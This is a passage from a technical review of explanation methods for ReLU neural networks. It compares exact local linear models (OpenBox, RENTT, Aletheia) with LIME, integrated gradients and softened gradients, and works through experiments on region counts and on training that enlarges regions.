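| Sudjianto and colleagues | Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 2.6 |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | FICO credit data | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.06 |

The FICO network had nearly as many regions as training rows. Once every region has one row, only about 470 rows are left, so at most about 470 regions can hold more than one. At least 88% of the people in the training data must therefore have been the only person in their region.

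Sudjianto and colleagues report that 98.2% of the FICO regions held either a single row or rows of a single class. Only about 130 regions contained both outcomes. If everyone in a region had the same outcome, that region's data contain no information about what separates good credit risks from bad ones. The region's coefficients still describe the network exactly, but they reflect what it learned from people in other regions.

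In the circles data, 84.9% of the regions held a single row or rows of a single class. For the house prices, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, 52.9% of the regions held a single row. The largest region held 62 of the 1,600 points in the circles data and 20 of the roughly 400 houses in the house-price data.

Aletheia's performance figures show that some local linear models predict poorly outside their regions, so anyone who used them as explanations there would be badly misled. For the circles, performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random example of one class a higher score than a random example of the other. The model from the largest region had an AUC of 0.74 inside the region but only 0.50, the same as guessing, on all the training data. For the house prices, the average squared error of the largest region's model was about 15 times as high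 on all the training data as inside the region.

On the FICO data, however, Sudjianto and colleagues found that some of the ten largest regions had linear models that predicted well both inside the region and on all the training data. Such a model is exact for only a few people, but it could be an approximate explanation for many others. A network can therefore have thousands of regions without needing thousands of very different explanations. Sattelberg and colleagues caution that the number of regions is not always a good measure of a network's complexity, because they could group regions and keep much of the accuracy.

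### Too few regions or too many

Chu and colleagues also trained versions of their picture networks with sparse, non-negative weights, and report how many pictures the largest regions of these versions held. The version for ankle boots and bags had only three regions, containing 7,988, 9 and 3 of the 8,000 training pictures. The version for coats and pullovers had 18, and the largest contained 7,874 pictures, or 98.4%. In both versions, explaining a decision by its region would mean showing the same linear classifier for almost every training picture.

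Chu and colleagues compare the coat and pullover network to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which it sets aside a few troublesome pictures so that a linear classifier can separate the rest more easily. Their figures don't support this well. The classifier in the largest region was right on 89.4% of its pictures, while ordinary logistic regression, which fits one linear classifier to all the data, was right on 84.7% of the training pictures. But the network set aside only 126 pictures. Even if logistic regression got all of these wrong, leaving them out would raise its accuracy only to 86.1%.

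Most of the advantage must therefore come from a better linear classifier. The classifier from the largest region would correctly classify at least 88% of all 8,000 training pictures. For this network, the division into regions adds very little to the accuracy or the explanation.

These counts suggest a problem with using regions as explanations. If a network has very few regions, the explanation is close to one global linear model, and a user might as well replace the network with that model. An explanation from a network with very many regions is exact for a single case but doesn't show how the network treats similar people. The unconstrained picture networks fall between these extremes. For about half of the test pictures that Chu and colleagues sampled, the most similar picture had exactly the same coefficients.

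The comparison cannot show whether credit data need many regions or pictures need few. The picture network had ten hidden units and therefore at most 1,024 activation patterns, too few to give each of the 8,000 pictures its own region. The FICO network had 16 times as many hidden units. Ankle boots and bags are also very easy to tell apart, since logistic regression alone reached 99.7% accuracy on test pictures.

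How a network is trained also affects how many regions it has. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, a network trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, had 452 regions, while the same kind of network trained on the same task with SGD, a simpler algorithm, had 962.

A slightly better comparison in the table is between three networks that Sudjianto and colleagues trained with the same four layers of 40 hidden units. The number of regions rises from 64 with one input to 530 with two and 7,423 with 35. The formula for the average would lead us to expect this rise, but the data sets also differ in size and difficulty. The number of training rows also limits the FICO figure. With ten times as many rows, the same network might have tens of thousands of occupied regions, or most of the new people might fall into regions that are already occupied.

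### Region size and shape during training

Qi and colleagues tested whether a harder task produces more regions. They used random points in a square, each with a random label, so that a network could fit the data only by memorising it, and treated more points as a harder task. The network had two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. They counted all the regions in the square, including those without data.

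| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 passes through the data | Points per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 244 |

The number of regions rose at first and then fell steeply. With 10,000 points, the network kept fewer than 4% of its original regions and did not form an effective boundary between the classes. Each region held many points only because training had failed. When the data had a pattern to learn, two interlocking half-moons, the regions and the boundary became finer together during training.

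With three inputs, the number of regions fell less sharply. The same three layers of 32 units had about 12,657 regions before training. After 100 passes, they had 12,209 with 10,000 points and 6,163 with 100,000. Random labels make a task difficult in an unusual way, and networks this small may behave differently from large ones. Still, the experiment shows that training can change the number of regions much more than it did in Hanin and Rolnick's digit networks.

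In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) studied networks that learn without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network typically learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Muthivhi and van Zyl used the same main network for every training method and examined its regions on a flat slice of the input space that passes through three pictures from different classes.

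On MNIST, a classifier trained with labels had 12,817 regions on the slice and an accuracy of 88.0%. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 83.5%, and its regions had nearly three times the average area. The difference in region counts was larger on Fashion-MNIST, where the classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80.1%, and SimCLR had 8,080 regions and an accuracy of 75.7%.

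Self-supervised training may therefore make a local linear model hold over a larger area of the input space. But these networks were also less accurate. The slice also shows only two of the 784 dimensions, so a region that looks wide on it may be very thin in other directions.

The shapes of the regions varied much less than their sizes. On the slices, regions had about 3.5 sides on average with every method, so most probably had three or four sides. Their average elongation was that of a shape about one and a half times as long as it is wide.

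Muthivhi and van Zyl propose such measurements as reliable indicators of a network's quality, but their results are mixed. A network trained with MoCo, another self-supervised method, had more regions on MNIST than one trained with labels and triplet loss (8,731 against 7,365), but much lower accuracy (66.4% against 85.3%).

They also removed a part of one self-supervised network that normally prevents collapse, a failure in which the network gives almost the same output for every input. After about 150 training steps, only about 5% of the original regions remained. The variation among the network's outputs, a standard warning sign, began to decline gradually only at around step 400. Counting regions could therefore help engineers notice a collapse early. Someone choosing a network to explain also has reason to check its accuracy before preferring it for its large regions, because a network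 that ignores its input has the largest regions.

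## Experiments on whether a region's coefficients explain the output

A region's local linear model always reproduces the network's score, but its coefficients may still explain the score poorly. Experiments test this by comparing the coefficients with other explanations, or by changing the input and checking whether the coefficients still hold.

### OpenBox against LIME

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on their two pairs of clothing classes: ankle boots and bags, and coats and pullovers. LIME could not process all the test pictures within 24 hours, so they sampled 600 from each pair.

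For each picture, the OpenBox paper compared the network's probability for one class with the probabilities from the region's linear classifier (OpenBox) and from LIME's fitted model. OpenBox matched the network on every picture. LIME was somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some of its values lay outside the range from 0 to 1. The proof already guarantees that OpenBox matches the network, so its result shows only that the program works. The result for LIME is more informative because it shows that a linear model fitted around a picture can be badly wrong about the picture itself.

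Chu and colleagues then tested stability by pairing each picture with its nearest neighbour and measuring the cosine similarity between the two sets of coefficients, which is 1 when one set is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they are perpendicular. With OpenBox, the similarity was exactly 1 for about half the pictures. LIME's similarities were clearly lower. They conclude that LIME did worse on every picture, but they sorted the two methods' results separately, so their graph compares the overall distributions, not the results for each picture.

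The value of exactly 1 also follows from the construction, because two pictures in the same region have the same coefficients. The share of such pairs is mostly a result of the network having few regions, since it has only ten hidden units. The share would be far smaller in the FICO credit network, where most people in the training data were alone in their region. The measure also gives high scores to explanations that ignore the input, since an explanation that never changes would score 1 everywhere.

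The third experiment is the only one whose result does not largely follow from the proof. Chu and colleagues set the few pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and recorded how much the probability changed and how many pictures changed class. If an explanation identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should have a large effect. Removing the pixels OpenBox chose changed the probability more on average than removing those LIME chose, on both pairs of classes, and it changed the class of more pictures.

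However, they ran this test on the versions of their networks with sparse, non-negative weights, in which a single region held nearly all the training pictures. The test therefore shows mainly that a linear classifier's own weights explain its output better than LIME's estimate of them does, and it provides little evidence about networks with many regions.

OpenBox's lead was larger for boots and bags, where most of the probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1. Chu and colleagues point out that LIME has little to fit when the probabilities are this flat. OpenBox avoids the problem because it uses the scores before softmax, and LIME might have done better if it had been fitted to those scores too.

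In this test, it is better to rank pixels by coefficient times brightness than by coefficient alone, because inside a region, setting a pixel to zero changes the score by that product. Zeroing a black pixel has no effect on the score, even if that pixel has the largest coefficient.

Chu and colleagues also used the coefficients to examine four pictures that the constrained networks had confidently misclassified. One was a coat whose scattered mosaic pattern overlapped with more pixels that count towards pullovers than pixels that count towards coats. This plausibly explains the error, but an ordinary linear classifier could be inspected in the same way.

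### Small changes that alter the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if someone can alter the picture so that it looks the same and gets the same label but has a substantially different explanation. Their example is a doctor who uses the highlighted part of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. If a different part is highlighted in an indistinguishable scan with the same diagnosis, the doctor has little reason to trust either explanation.

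They tested simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input. Their main experiment used SqueezeNet, a pretrained network, and 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An algorithm changed each picture in up to 300 small steps, kept every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, and chose the version that changed the explanation most without changing the label. One variant of the algorithm reduced the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the centre of the highlighted area, and a third shifted the highlighting towards a chosen part of the picture.

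All three kinds of explanation were fragile. In the examples Ghorbani and colleagues show, no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels, but the highlighting moved to parts of the picture that a person would not consider relevant.

The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues searches for the small change to a picture that would alter the explanation fastest. In a ReLU network, a change too small to leave the region does not alter a simple gradient, because the coefficients are constant inside a region. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, during the search. The pictures they found also worked against the original ReLU network, where a simple gradient can change only when the picture crosses a border between regions.

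Chu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that existing methods are inconsistent, and present OpenBox as the remedy. But OpenBox's coefficients are the simple gradients of the class scores, one of the explanations that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked. The attack used the gradients' absolute values, scaled to add up to 1, which can't change unless the coefficients do. OpenBox guarantees stability only up to the linear region's border, and a photograph classifier has many more borders than a network with ten hidden units.

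*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) offers evidence on how much explanations differ between ordinary similar pictures, which an attack doesn't show because it finds the worst picture nearby. As plain ReLU networks get deeper, their gradients increasingly resemble white noise, in which the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next. The problem is much smaller in residual networks (resnets), which have extra connections that let signals skip layers. The paper studies gradients because training depends on them, but its finding applies equally to the coefficients of local linear models.

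If gradients resemble noise, either many borders lie close together or the coefficients change a lot at some of them. The number of regions alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an experiment on stability should also measure how much the coefficients change.

### Two exact accounts of one loan

Stability matters more because people can disagree about how to turn a network's coefficients into an explanation. The loan applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.4 is an example. The score is 0.6, and the local linear model is x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value gives 0.8 for income and −1.2 for debt, and the constant adds 1. By this method, debt is the larger factor.

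Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and reference values. With (0, 0) as the reference, unit A is on throughout, but unit B switches on five sixths of the way along. The coefficients are therefore (2, −2) for the first five sixths of the line and (1, −3) for the rest, which gives averages of 1.83 and −2.17. Multiplying these by 0.8 and 0.4 gives 1.47 for income and −0.87 for debt, so income is now the larger factor.

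| Method | Income | Debt | Constant or reference score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times value | 0.80 | −1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.47 | −0.87 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients from (1.0, 0.1) | −0.20 | −0.90 | 1.70 | 0.60 |

All three rows add up to the network's score, and none contains an error. In the last row, the reference is another applicant from the same region, so the line between the two applicants stays inside that region. Integrated gradients therefore reduces to the region's coefficients times the differences between the two applicants' inputs.

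In practice, programs add up the gradient at a limited number of points on the line; Ghorbani and colleagues used 100. For the loan applicant, using 100 points gives 1.464 and −0.868, which add up to 0.596, slightly off the correct total. A program that located the borders along the line could avoid this error.

The methods disagree because they measure different things. The region's coefficients show the effect of a small change. If income rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.1, whereas the average of 1.83 would wrongly predict a rise of 0.18. Integrated gradients divides the whole difference in score between the applicant and the reference among the features, so it can attribute part of the score to a feature even when a small change in that feature would have no effect. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the coefficient is 0, but integrated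 gradients with a reference of 0 attributes the full score of 1 to x.

An average coefficient is also useful for predicting the effect of a larger change, if the average is taken over that change. If the applicant's income falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the score falls from 0.6 to 0. The region's coefficient predicts a fall of only 0.4, and the average from (0, 0) predicts 0.73. Averaging between the two incomes, with debt fixed at 0.4, gives a coefficient of 1.5, which correctly predicts the fall of 0.6. A lender therefore has to choose the comparison before choosing the explanation, and can't determine the right comparison from the network alone.

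### RENTT and "ground truth"

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* uses one of these accounts as the standard for judging the others. It introduces RENTT, which rewrites a network as an equivalent decision tree. Each branch fixes the on/off states of the ReLUs in another layer, and each leaf holds the local linear model of one region. Like OpenBox, RENTT builds only the branches that the data reach.

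The paper distinguishes a feature's effect, which is its coefficient, from its contribution, which is the coefficient times the feature's value. Many methods leave this distinction vague. The paper takes the contributions as ground truth and compares them with those from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. BreakDown fixes the features at their actual values one after another and records how the average prediction changes. Most of the networks were very small, with two hidden layers of eight and four units.

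The paper measures disagreement as the typical difference between two methods' values, divided by the average size of those values. On the regression tasks, the three other methods differed from RENTT by 153% to 549%. On the classification tasks, they differed from RENTT by about 1,700% to 10,400%, but from one another by only 44% to 496%. The paper concludes that existing methods fail to capture the true importance of features.

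The paper's simplest test suggests that RENTT and SHAP differ mainly in how they define importance. One network learned the function 4x₀ + x₁ + 0.001x₂ almost perfectly, so a single linear function describes it everywhere. The average value of x₀ was about 0.1. For an input with x₀ = 0.1, RENTT gives x₀ a contribution of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. SHAP measures from the average, so it gives 4 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0. The two methods agree about the function and differ only in their starting point. The paper reports that this offset accounts for most of the gap between RENTT and SHAP on the function, and it acknowledges that "importance" has several meanings. Calling one of those meanings ground truth therefore counts other methods as wrong for using a different definition.

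The much larger gaps in classification may also come partly from a difference in units. RENTT calculates its contributions from the scores before softmax, while LIME and SHAP normally explain the output probabilities. A contribution to a score can be many times larger than any possible change in a probability.

LIME did have a problem with another simple function, |x|. The network had learned the correct slopes of −1 and 1, and RENTT recovered them, but LIME's values formed plateaus whose shape depended on its settings.

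Another experiment avoids the dispute over definitions by applying each method to both the original network and its equivalent tree. LIME, SHAP and BreakDown use only a model's outputs, so they should give nearly identical explanations for two models with identical outputs. On the numerical tasks, BreakDown's explanations typically differed by less than 5%, and those of LIME and SHAP by about 2% to 58%. The differences were much larger on most of the classification tasks, often exceeding 200%.

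Random sampling could explain some of the differences for LIME and SHAP. But differences this large are strange for methods that use only a model's outputs, so the two models may not have returned their outputs in quite the same form. The paper suggests that very small average values may have inflated the percentages. Until someone separates these causes, the result is weak evidence against the three methods.

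RENTT also ranks features overall by averaging its regional contributions. The average gives a region with one row of data the same weight as a region with hundreds. On five of the data sets, the rankings agreed well with those of two methods based on Shapley values. On the largest data set, about forest cover, the agreement score was about −0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The equal weighting may have contributed to this.

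RENTT's clearest advantage is speed. Once the tree was built, RENTT produced local explanations 300 to 500 times as fast as LIME and at least 1,800 times as fast as SHAP. But by the paper's estimate, building the tree for a network with 10,000 hidden units would require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary gradient gives the coefficients for a single decision without the tree.

### Smoothing and softened gates

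Other work replaces the exact coefficients, which are too erratic to read, with something steadier. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that the saliency maps of ordinary networks barely resemble the picture they explain. Training a network to resist small changes to its input makes its maps clearer. For a network that is already trained, the paper mentions integrating along a path or averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the picture.

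Averaging over noisy copies mixes the coefficients of nearby regions. Suppose the noise in the loan applicant's income and debt is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unit A is then on in 92% of the copies and unit B in 76%. The average coefficient is 2 × 0.92 − 0.76 = 1.08 for income and −2 × 0.92 − 0.76 = −2.60 for debt.

*Tapping Into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) gets a similar effect without making copies. It replaces each ReLU's hard gate, a multiplier of 0 or 1, with a soft gate that divides the unit's weighted sum by 0.3 and applies a sigmoid. A unit exactly on its border then gets a multiplier of 0.5, a unit that is strongly on gets nearly 1, and a unit that is only just off still contributes. Satkiewicz uses the soft gates only to calculate the explanation, so the network's score does not change.

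| Coefficients at (0.8, 0.4) | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| The region's own | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| Average over noisy copies | 1.08 | −2.60 |
| Soft gates | 0.92 | −2.24 |
| Average along the line from (0, 0) | 1.83 | −2.17 |

Only the first row gives the true effect of a small change. The others are approximate, but they vary less from one input to the next.

Satkiewicz justifies the change with the hypothesis that a trained network approximates a simpler model, which is linear in the paths through its hidden units, and that the hard gates add noise that hides this model. Under this hypothesis, units with strongly positive sums belong to the simpler model, while units with sums near zero switch on and off because of accidental details of the input.

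The evidence in this first paper is visual. Using three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, Satkiewicz changed pictures in ten steps along the softened gradients of a chosen class. Features of that class became visible, whereas ordinary gradients produced barely discernible patterns. The same gate setting worked for all three networks, and any divisor between about 0.15 and 0.5 gave similar pictures. The method worked less well on a newer version of one of the networks. The recognisable pictures are encouraging, but they don't establish that the hypothesis is right or that the visible features determined the original decision.

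*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), a rewritten version with added measurements, justifies the soft gate as an average. If a unit's weighted sum is normally distributed around its present value for similar inputs, the average of its hard gate over those inputs is a smooth curve between 0 and 1. In the loan network, a soft gate with this shape and a width matched to the noise gives exactly the same values as the noisy copies, 1.08 and −2.60. With several layers, the match is only approximate and depends on assuming that nearby units vary independently.

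Satkiewicz and colleagues took four existing explanation methods that use gradients and replaced the gradient in each with their own version. They tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with three networks and five measures of faithfulness, stability and how well an explanation locates the object. The replacement did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons.

Of the 60 comparisons, the 40 on ResNet50 and VGG11 are more relevant here because both are ReLU networks. The other 20 use a transformer, where the method differs from the gradient for reasons unrelated to ReLUs. According to the paper, the method without softening gives the same result as the gradient at ReLUs. Comparing plain gradients with soft gates in ResNet50 and VGG11 therefore directly tests the region's own coefficients against a blurred version of them.

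The largest gains came from a method that changes the picture in a few steps, usually five, recalculates the softened gradient after each step, and uses the total change as the explanation. It reduced average infidelity by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5 compared with the same procedure using ordinary gradients. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes. If the input stays inside a region, the region's coefficients predict the change in score exactly. A softened explanation can predict scores better only for larger changes that leave the region, so these gains concern the network's behaviour over a wider area.

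### Explanations from paths

Soft gates let in some signal from units that are off. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* does the opposite and leaves out some of the units that are on. A small example in the paper has two inputs and three hidden units:

- C = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- D = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4)
- E = max(0, C − D + 2)

The output is E − 1, and a positive output means the positive class. For the input (1, 4), C is 3, D is 1 and E is 4, so the output is 3. All three units are on, so the local linear model is 5 − 2x₁. The coefficient of x₂ is 0 because increasing x₂ by 1 raises the output by 1 through C and lowers it by 1 through D.

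The paper objects that this explanation mixes evidence for the positive class with evidence against it. The paper instead keeps only the path through C and E, whose linear function is x₂ − x₁. On this account, x₂ supports the positive class.

This shows something about the network's inner workings that the coefficient of 0 hides, but it could mislead someone into raising x₂ to increase the output. If x₂ rises from 4 to 5, C and D each rise by 1, and the output is still 3. The explanation is also no longer exact, because the path's function gives 4 instead of 3, even with the network's remaining constant of 1 added.

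For larger networks, the method starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. In each layer, it keeps a limited number of units that favour the chosen class more than an average unit. It can also follow one unit of the last layer at a time. In a picture of a fox, this separated a path that responded to the eyes from a path that responded to an ear. In a picture of a mantis that the network mistook for a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that looked like bars.

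The paper also compares several methods on VGG-16, an image classifier adapted to ten ImageNet classes. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty picture in order of importance and records how quickly the network's performance rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly performance falls. A good explanation has a high insertion value and a low deletion value.

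| Explanation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Region's coefficients | 0.822 | 0.255 |
| Coefficients times input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 |
| Pathwise explanation | 0.936 | 0.179 |

Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the picture instead of a blank one. The region's coefficients had the worst insertion value of the paper's seven methods. Multiplying them by the input helped, as expected from the arithmetic of deleting a pixel, but integrated gradients still did clearly better. The pathwise method was slightly ahead on insertion and slightly behind on deletion, and the paper gives no margins of error for these differences.

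This result is the least favourable to regions among these experiments, but it is expected because regions are small. Removing a large share of a picture's pixels moves the input across many borders, and the first region's coefficients may not remain useful beyond them. Integrated gradients is better suited to the test because it averages gradients along a path that resembles the gradual removal of the picture. The test is still relevant to a user who asks which parts of a photograph the decision depended on, and the exact coefficients are a poor answer to that question.

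### Coefficients on features that carry no information

A coefficient can also mislead when the network has only one region and none of these problems arises. Suppose a lender records each applicant's total income x₁ and how much of it was a one-off bonus x₂. Only regular pay affects whether people repay, and bonuses are unrelated to regular pay. The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which equals regular pay. A ReLU network can compute it with one hidden unit, max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is active for everyone with regular pay.

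The feature x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise. The coefficient of x₂ is −1, although x₂ on its own contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature.

An applicant with regular pay of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.2 has a total income of 0.8. Multiplying the coefficients by the values gives 0.8 for total income and −0.2 for the bonus. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives the same numbers. Without the bonus, the applicant's total income would also have been 0.2 lower, and their score would still have been 0.6. But the applicant could easily conclude from the −0.2 that the bonus counted against them.

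A bank that checks the signs of coefficients could make a related mistake. It might see that a larger bonus lowers the score, decide that this is wrong, and reject a model that works correctly.

The coefficient of −1 still describes the model correctly, because the score falls if a clerk enters a larger bonus and leaves total income unchanged. Someone who wants to check the network's calculations, or to find out how an applicant could manipulate it, needs this information. The coefficient misleads only readers who take it as a fact about applicants, for example by concluding that people with bonuses are worse risks.

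A lender can detect the problem by also calculating each feature's covariance with the score across many applicants. In this example, the covariance is zero for the bonus and positive for total income. But the calculation needs more than one applicant, and in a network like the one for the FICO data, most regions contain only one.

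## Experiments that enlarge, constrain or merge regions

Engineers can deal with very small regions in two ways. They can train the network so that fewer borders pass close to the data, in which case the explanations are still exact, but for a different network. Or they can keep the existing network, merge its regions into a few groups and fit a new linear model to each group, though these models no longer reproduce the network's output exactly.

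### Training that pushes borders away

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, add the distance to the nearest border to the training objective. Ordinary training minimises a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. Their version minimises the sum, over all training examples, of

loss − λ × min(|z| / ‖∇z‖).

Here z is a hidden unit's weighted sum, ‖∇z‖ is the length of its coefficient vector, and the minimum is over all hidden units. The number λ sets how much distance counts relative to accuracy.

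The loan applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.4 is 0.14 from the nearest border, which belongs to unit B. Suppose training changed B from max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9). The distance would rise to 0.21, but the applicant's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The coefficients would hold for larger changes in income and debt, but they would describe a slightly different model.

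Moving a border away from one applicant can also move it towards another. If applicants fill the input space without gaps, a border among them is always close to someone. Training can then increase the distance between applicants and borders by lining up several borders, moving them to where there are few applicants, or pushing them out of the data altogether. If it pushed every border out, the network would be a single linear model for all the applicants, and only the loss prevents this.

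The objective is hard to optimise because only the nearest border counts at each example, and dividing by ‖∇z‖ lets the distance term grow without limit. Lee and colleagues therefore require every |z| to be at least 1, so that making ‖∇z‖ small is enough to make the distance large. This condition doesn't limit which functions the network can represent, as long as no example lies exactly on a border, because a unit can be rescaled without changing the network's output. For example, multiplying B's weights and constant by 5 raises the applicant's weighted sum from 0.2 to 1, and dividing B's output weight by 5 keeps the score unchanged. Support vector machines use the same kind of condition. The final method, as these machines often do, penalises values of |z| below 1 instead of forbidding them.

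Computing the distance requires the coefficients of every hidden unit at every training example. Lee and colleagues obtain them by sending specially constructed inputs through the network in parallel, and the number of these inputs grows in proportion to the number of input variables. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 variables, so for images this large they use a random subset. They applied the method to fully connected, residual and recurrent networks and report that it enlarges the regions effectively.

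The distance in the objective is a cautious measure of reach because it assumes the input changes in the worst direction. Someone who asks only about income needs only the reach along income. Our applicant's income can fall by 0.2 before a unit switches, more than the 0.14 the distance guarantees.

People may also want to know how far all the inputs can change at once. Lee and colleagues consider checking every corner of a box around the input, but the number of corners doubles with each variable. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives a formula that avoids this check by dividing |z| by the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of by the length of the coefficient vector. For unit B this gives 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the applicant's income and debt can each change by up to 0.1 without crossing B's border.

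### When the region reaches the decision boundary

Croce and colleagues enlarge regions to guarantee that no small change to an input alters the decision, whereas Lee and colleagues do it to keep the coefficients the same. A network with a steep but constant slope has stable coefficients, but a small change to the input could easily flip its decision.

Their penalty for one training example is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

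Here d_B is the distance to the nearest region border, and d_D is the distance to the decision boundary, calculated from the local linear model. d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the example. Each term of the penalty falls to zero once its distance reaches the target γ, so the penalty doesn't push borders any further than that. Early in training, Croce and colleagues average the penalty over several of the nearest borders, because moving one border at a time is slow.

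With both targets at 0.2, the applicant's penalty is 0.29 for the region border and 0.05 for the decision boundary, which is 0.19 away. After the change to unit B, the border is 0.21 away, so its penalty is zero. The decision boundary is now 0.16 away, so its penalty rises to 0.21. The total penalty falls from 0.34 to 0.21.

Croce and colleagues prove that if the decision boundary is closer than the nearest region border, the distance to the decision boundary, d_D, is exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. Otherwise, the distance to the border, d_B, is only a lower limit on that size. In the original loan network, the border is at 0.14 and the decision boundary is at 0.19, so the theorem guarantees only that no change smaller than 0.14 leads to refusal. After the change to unit B, it guarantees that the smallest change that leads to refusal is 0.16.

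A "why not" explanation therefore needs a region that reaches the decision boundary, but extending the region further adds little. Croce and colleagues could calculate exactly the smallest change that would have altered the outcome for up to 99% of test inputs, depending on the data set. For those inputs, a program can give a provably correct answer. The answer may still be hard to use, because the smallest change to a photograph usually alters hundreds of pixels slightly.

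Croce and colleagues also pictured the regions of two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 100 units trained on 128 points in the plane, and another with 1,024 units trained on handwritten digits. The regions were visibly larger with the penalty in both cases, although the second picture shows only a flat slice of the input space through three training images. They report that their networks match or improve on the best robust classifiers of the time in test error and robustness.

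### Non-negative weights and quiet units

Chu and colleagues wanted coefficients that people could read, so they required their networks' weights to be non-negative and encouraged most of them to be zero. The number of occupied regions also fell, although they had not aimed for larger regions.

| Data | Patterns without constraints | Patterns with constraints | Test accuracy without | Test accuracy with |
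|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 266 | 41 | – | – |
| Ankle boots and bags | 78 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Coats and pullovers | 23 | 18 | 0.868 | 0.867 |

Part of the fall for images occurs because pixel values are never negative. If a unit's weights are also non-negative, its weighted sum plus bias cannot be less than the bias. When the bias is positive, the unit is therefore on for every possible image and creates no region boundary among them.

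The borders that remain are easier to interpret. Brightening a pixel can only switch units on, so a unit that is on indicates that the picture resembles its pattern of weights. In the network for boots and bags, only two of the ten units' inequalities are needed to define the largest region, and the weights of one unit resemble a boot while those of the other resemble a bag. These inequalities are a short, readable explanation of why a picture is in the region, but they give almost no information about any particular training picture because nearly every one is in that region.

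Judging by eye, Chu and colleagues also find the coefficients themselves much clearer. Those for coats highlight the collar and breast, and those for pullovers highlight the shoulders. The decision still depends on the difference between the two classes' coefficients, so a reader has to subtract one image from the other.

This subtraction also explains why the constrained network does so much better than logistic regression with the same constraints, which reached a test accuracy of only 0.698 on coats and pullovers. Logistic regression has a single score, and with non-negative weights, bright pixels can only count towards one class. Swapping which class the score counts towards raised its accuracy to 0.791. The network has a separate score for each class, so the difference between the scores can have coefficients of both signs. Ordinary logistic regression is the fairer comparison. It reached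 0.839, and the constrained network beats it by less than 3 percentage points.

A penalty on the units' activity can also reduce the number of regions. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, trained a network with six hidden units on a rule with ten yes/no inputs. The answer is yes if v₁ and v₃ are both true, or if v₂ is true and v₃ is false. The other seven inputs are noise. The paper's clusters are the original activation patterns, so no regions are merged and the explanations stay exact.

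The network got every case right both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, it used three patterns. One covers all the cases where the answer is no, and each of the other two corresponds to one half of the rule. The coefficient of v₂ is zero in the half that does not mention it. Without the penalty, the network used eight patterns, one for each combination of v₁, v₂ and v₃.

Even so, the coefficients explain very little in this example, less than the list of which cases share a pattern. In the pattern for "v₁ and v₃", the coefficient of v₁ is positive. But v₁ can only be true or false, and making it false always moves the input to another region. Only v₂ and the noise inputs can change within the region, and they don't affect the answer.

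Picchiotti and Gori also applied the method to a network that predicted survival on the Titanic with 77% accuracy, and again found three patterns. One contained only third-class men, 4% of the passengers, and the network predicted that all of them would die. Another contained only first-class women, 16% of the passengers, and the network predicted that all of them would survive. The remaining 80% shared one linear model. Greater age counted in favour of survival for the first-class women and against it in the other two groups. Both networks had only six hidden units, and Picchiotti and Gori acknowledge that the number of clusters could become high.

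### Merging in Aletheia

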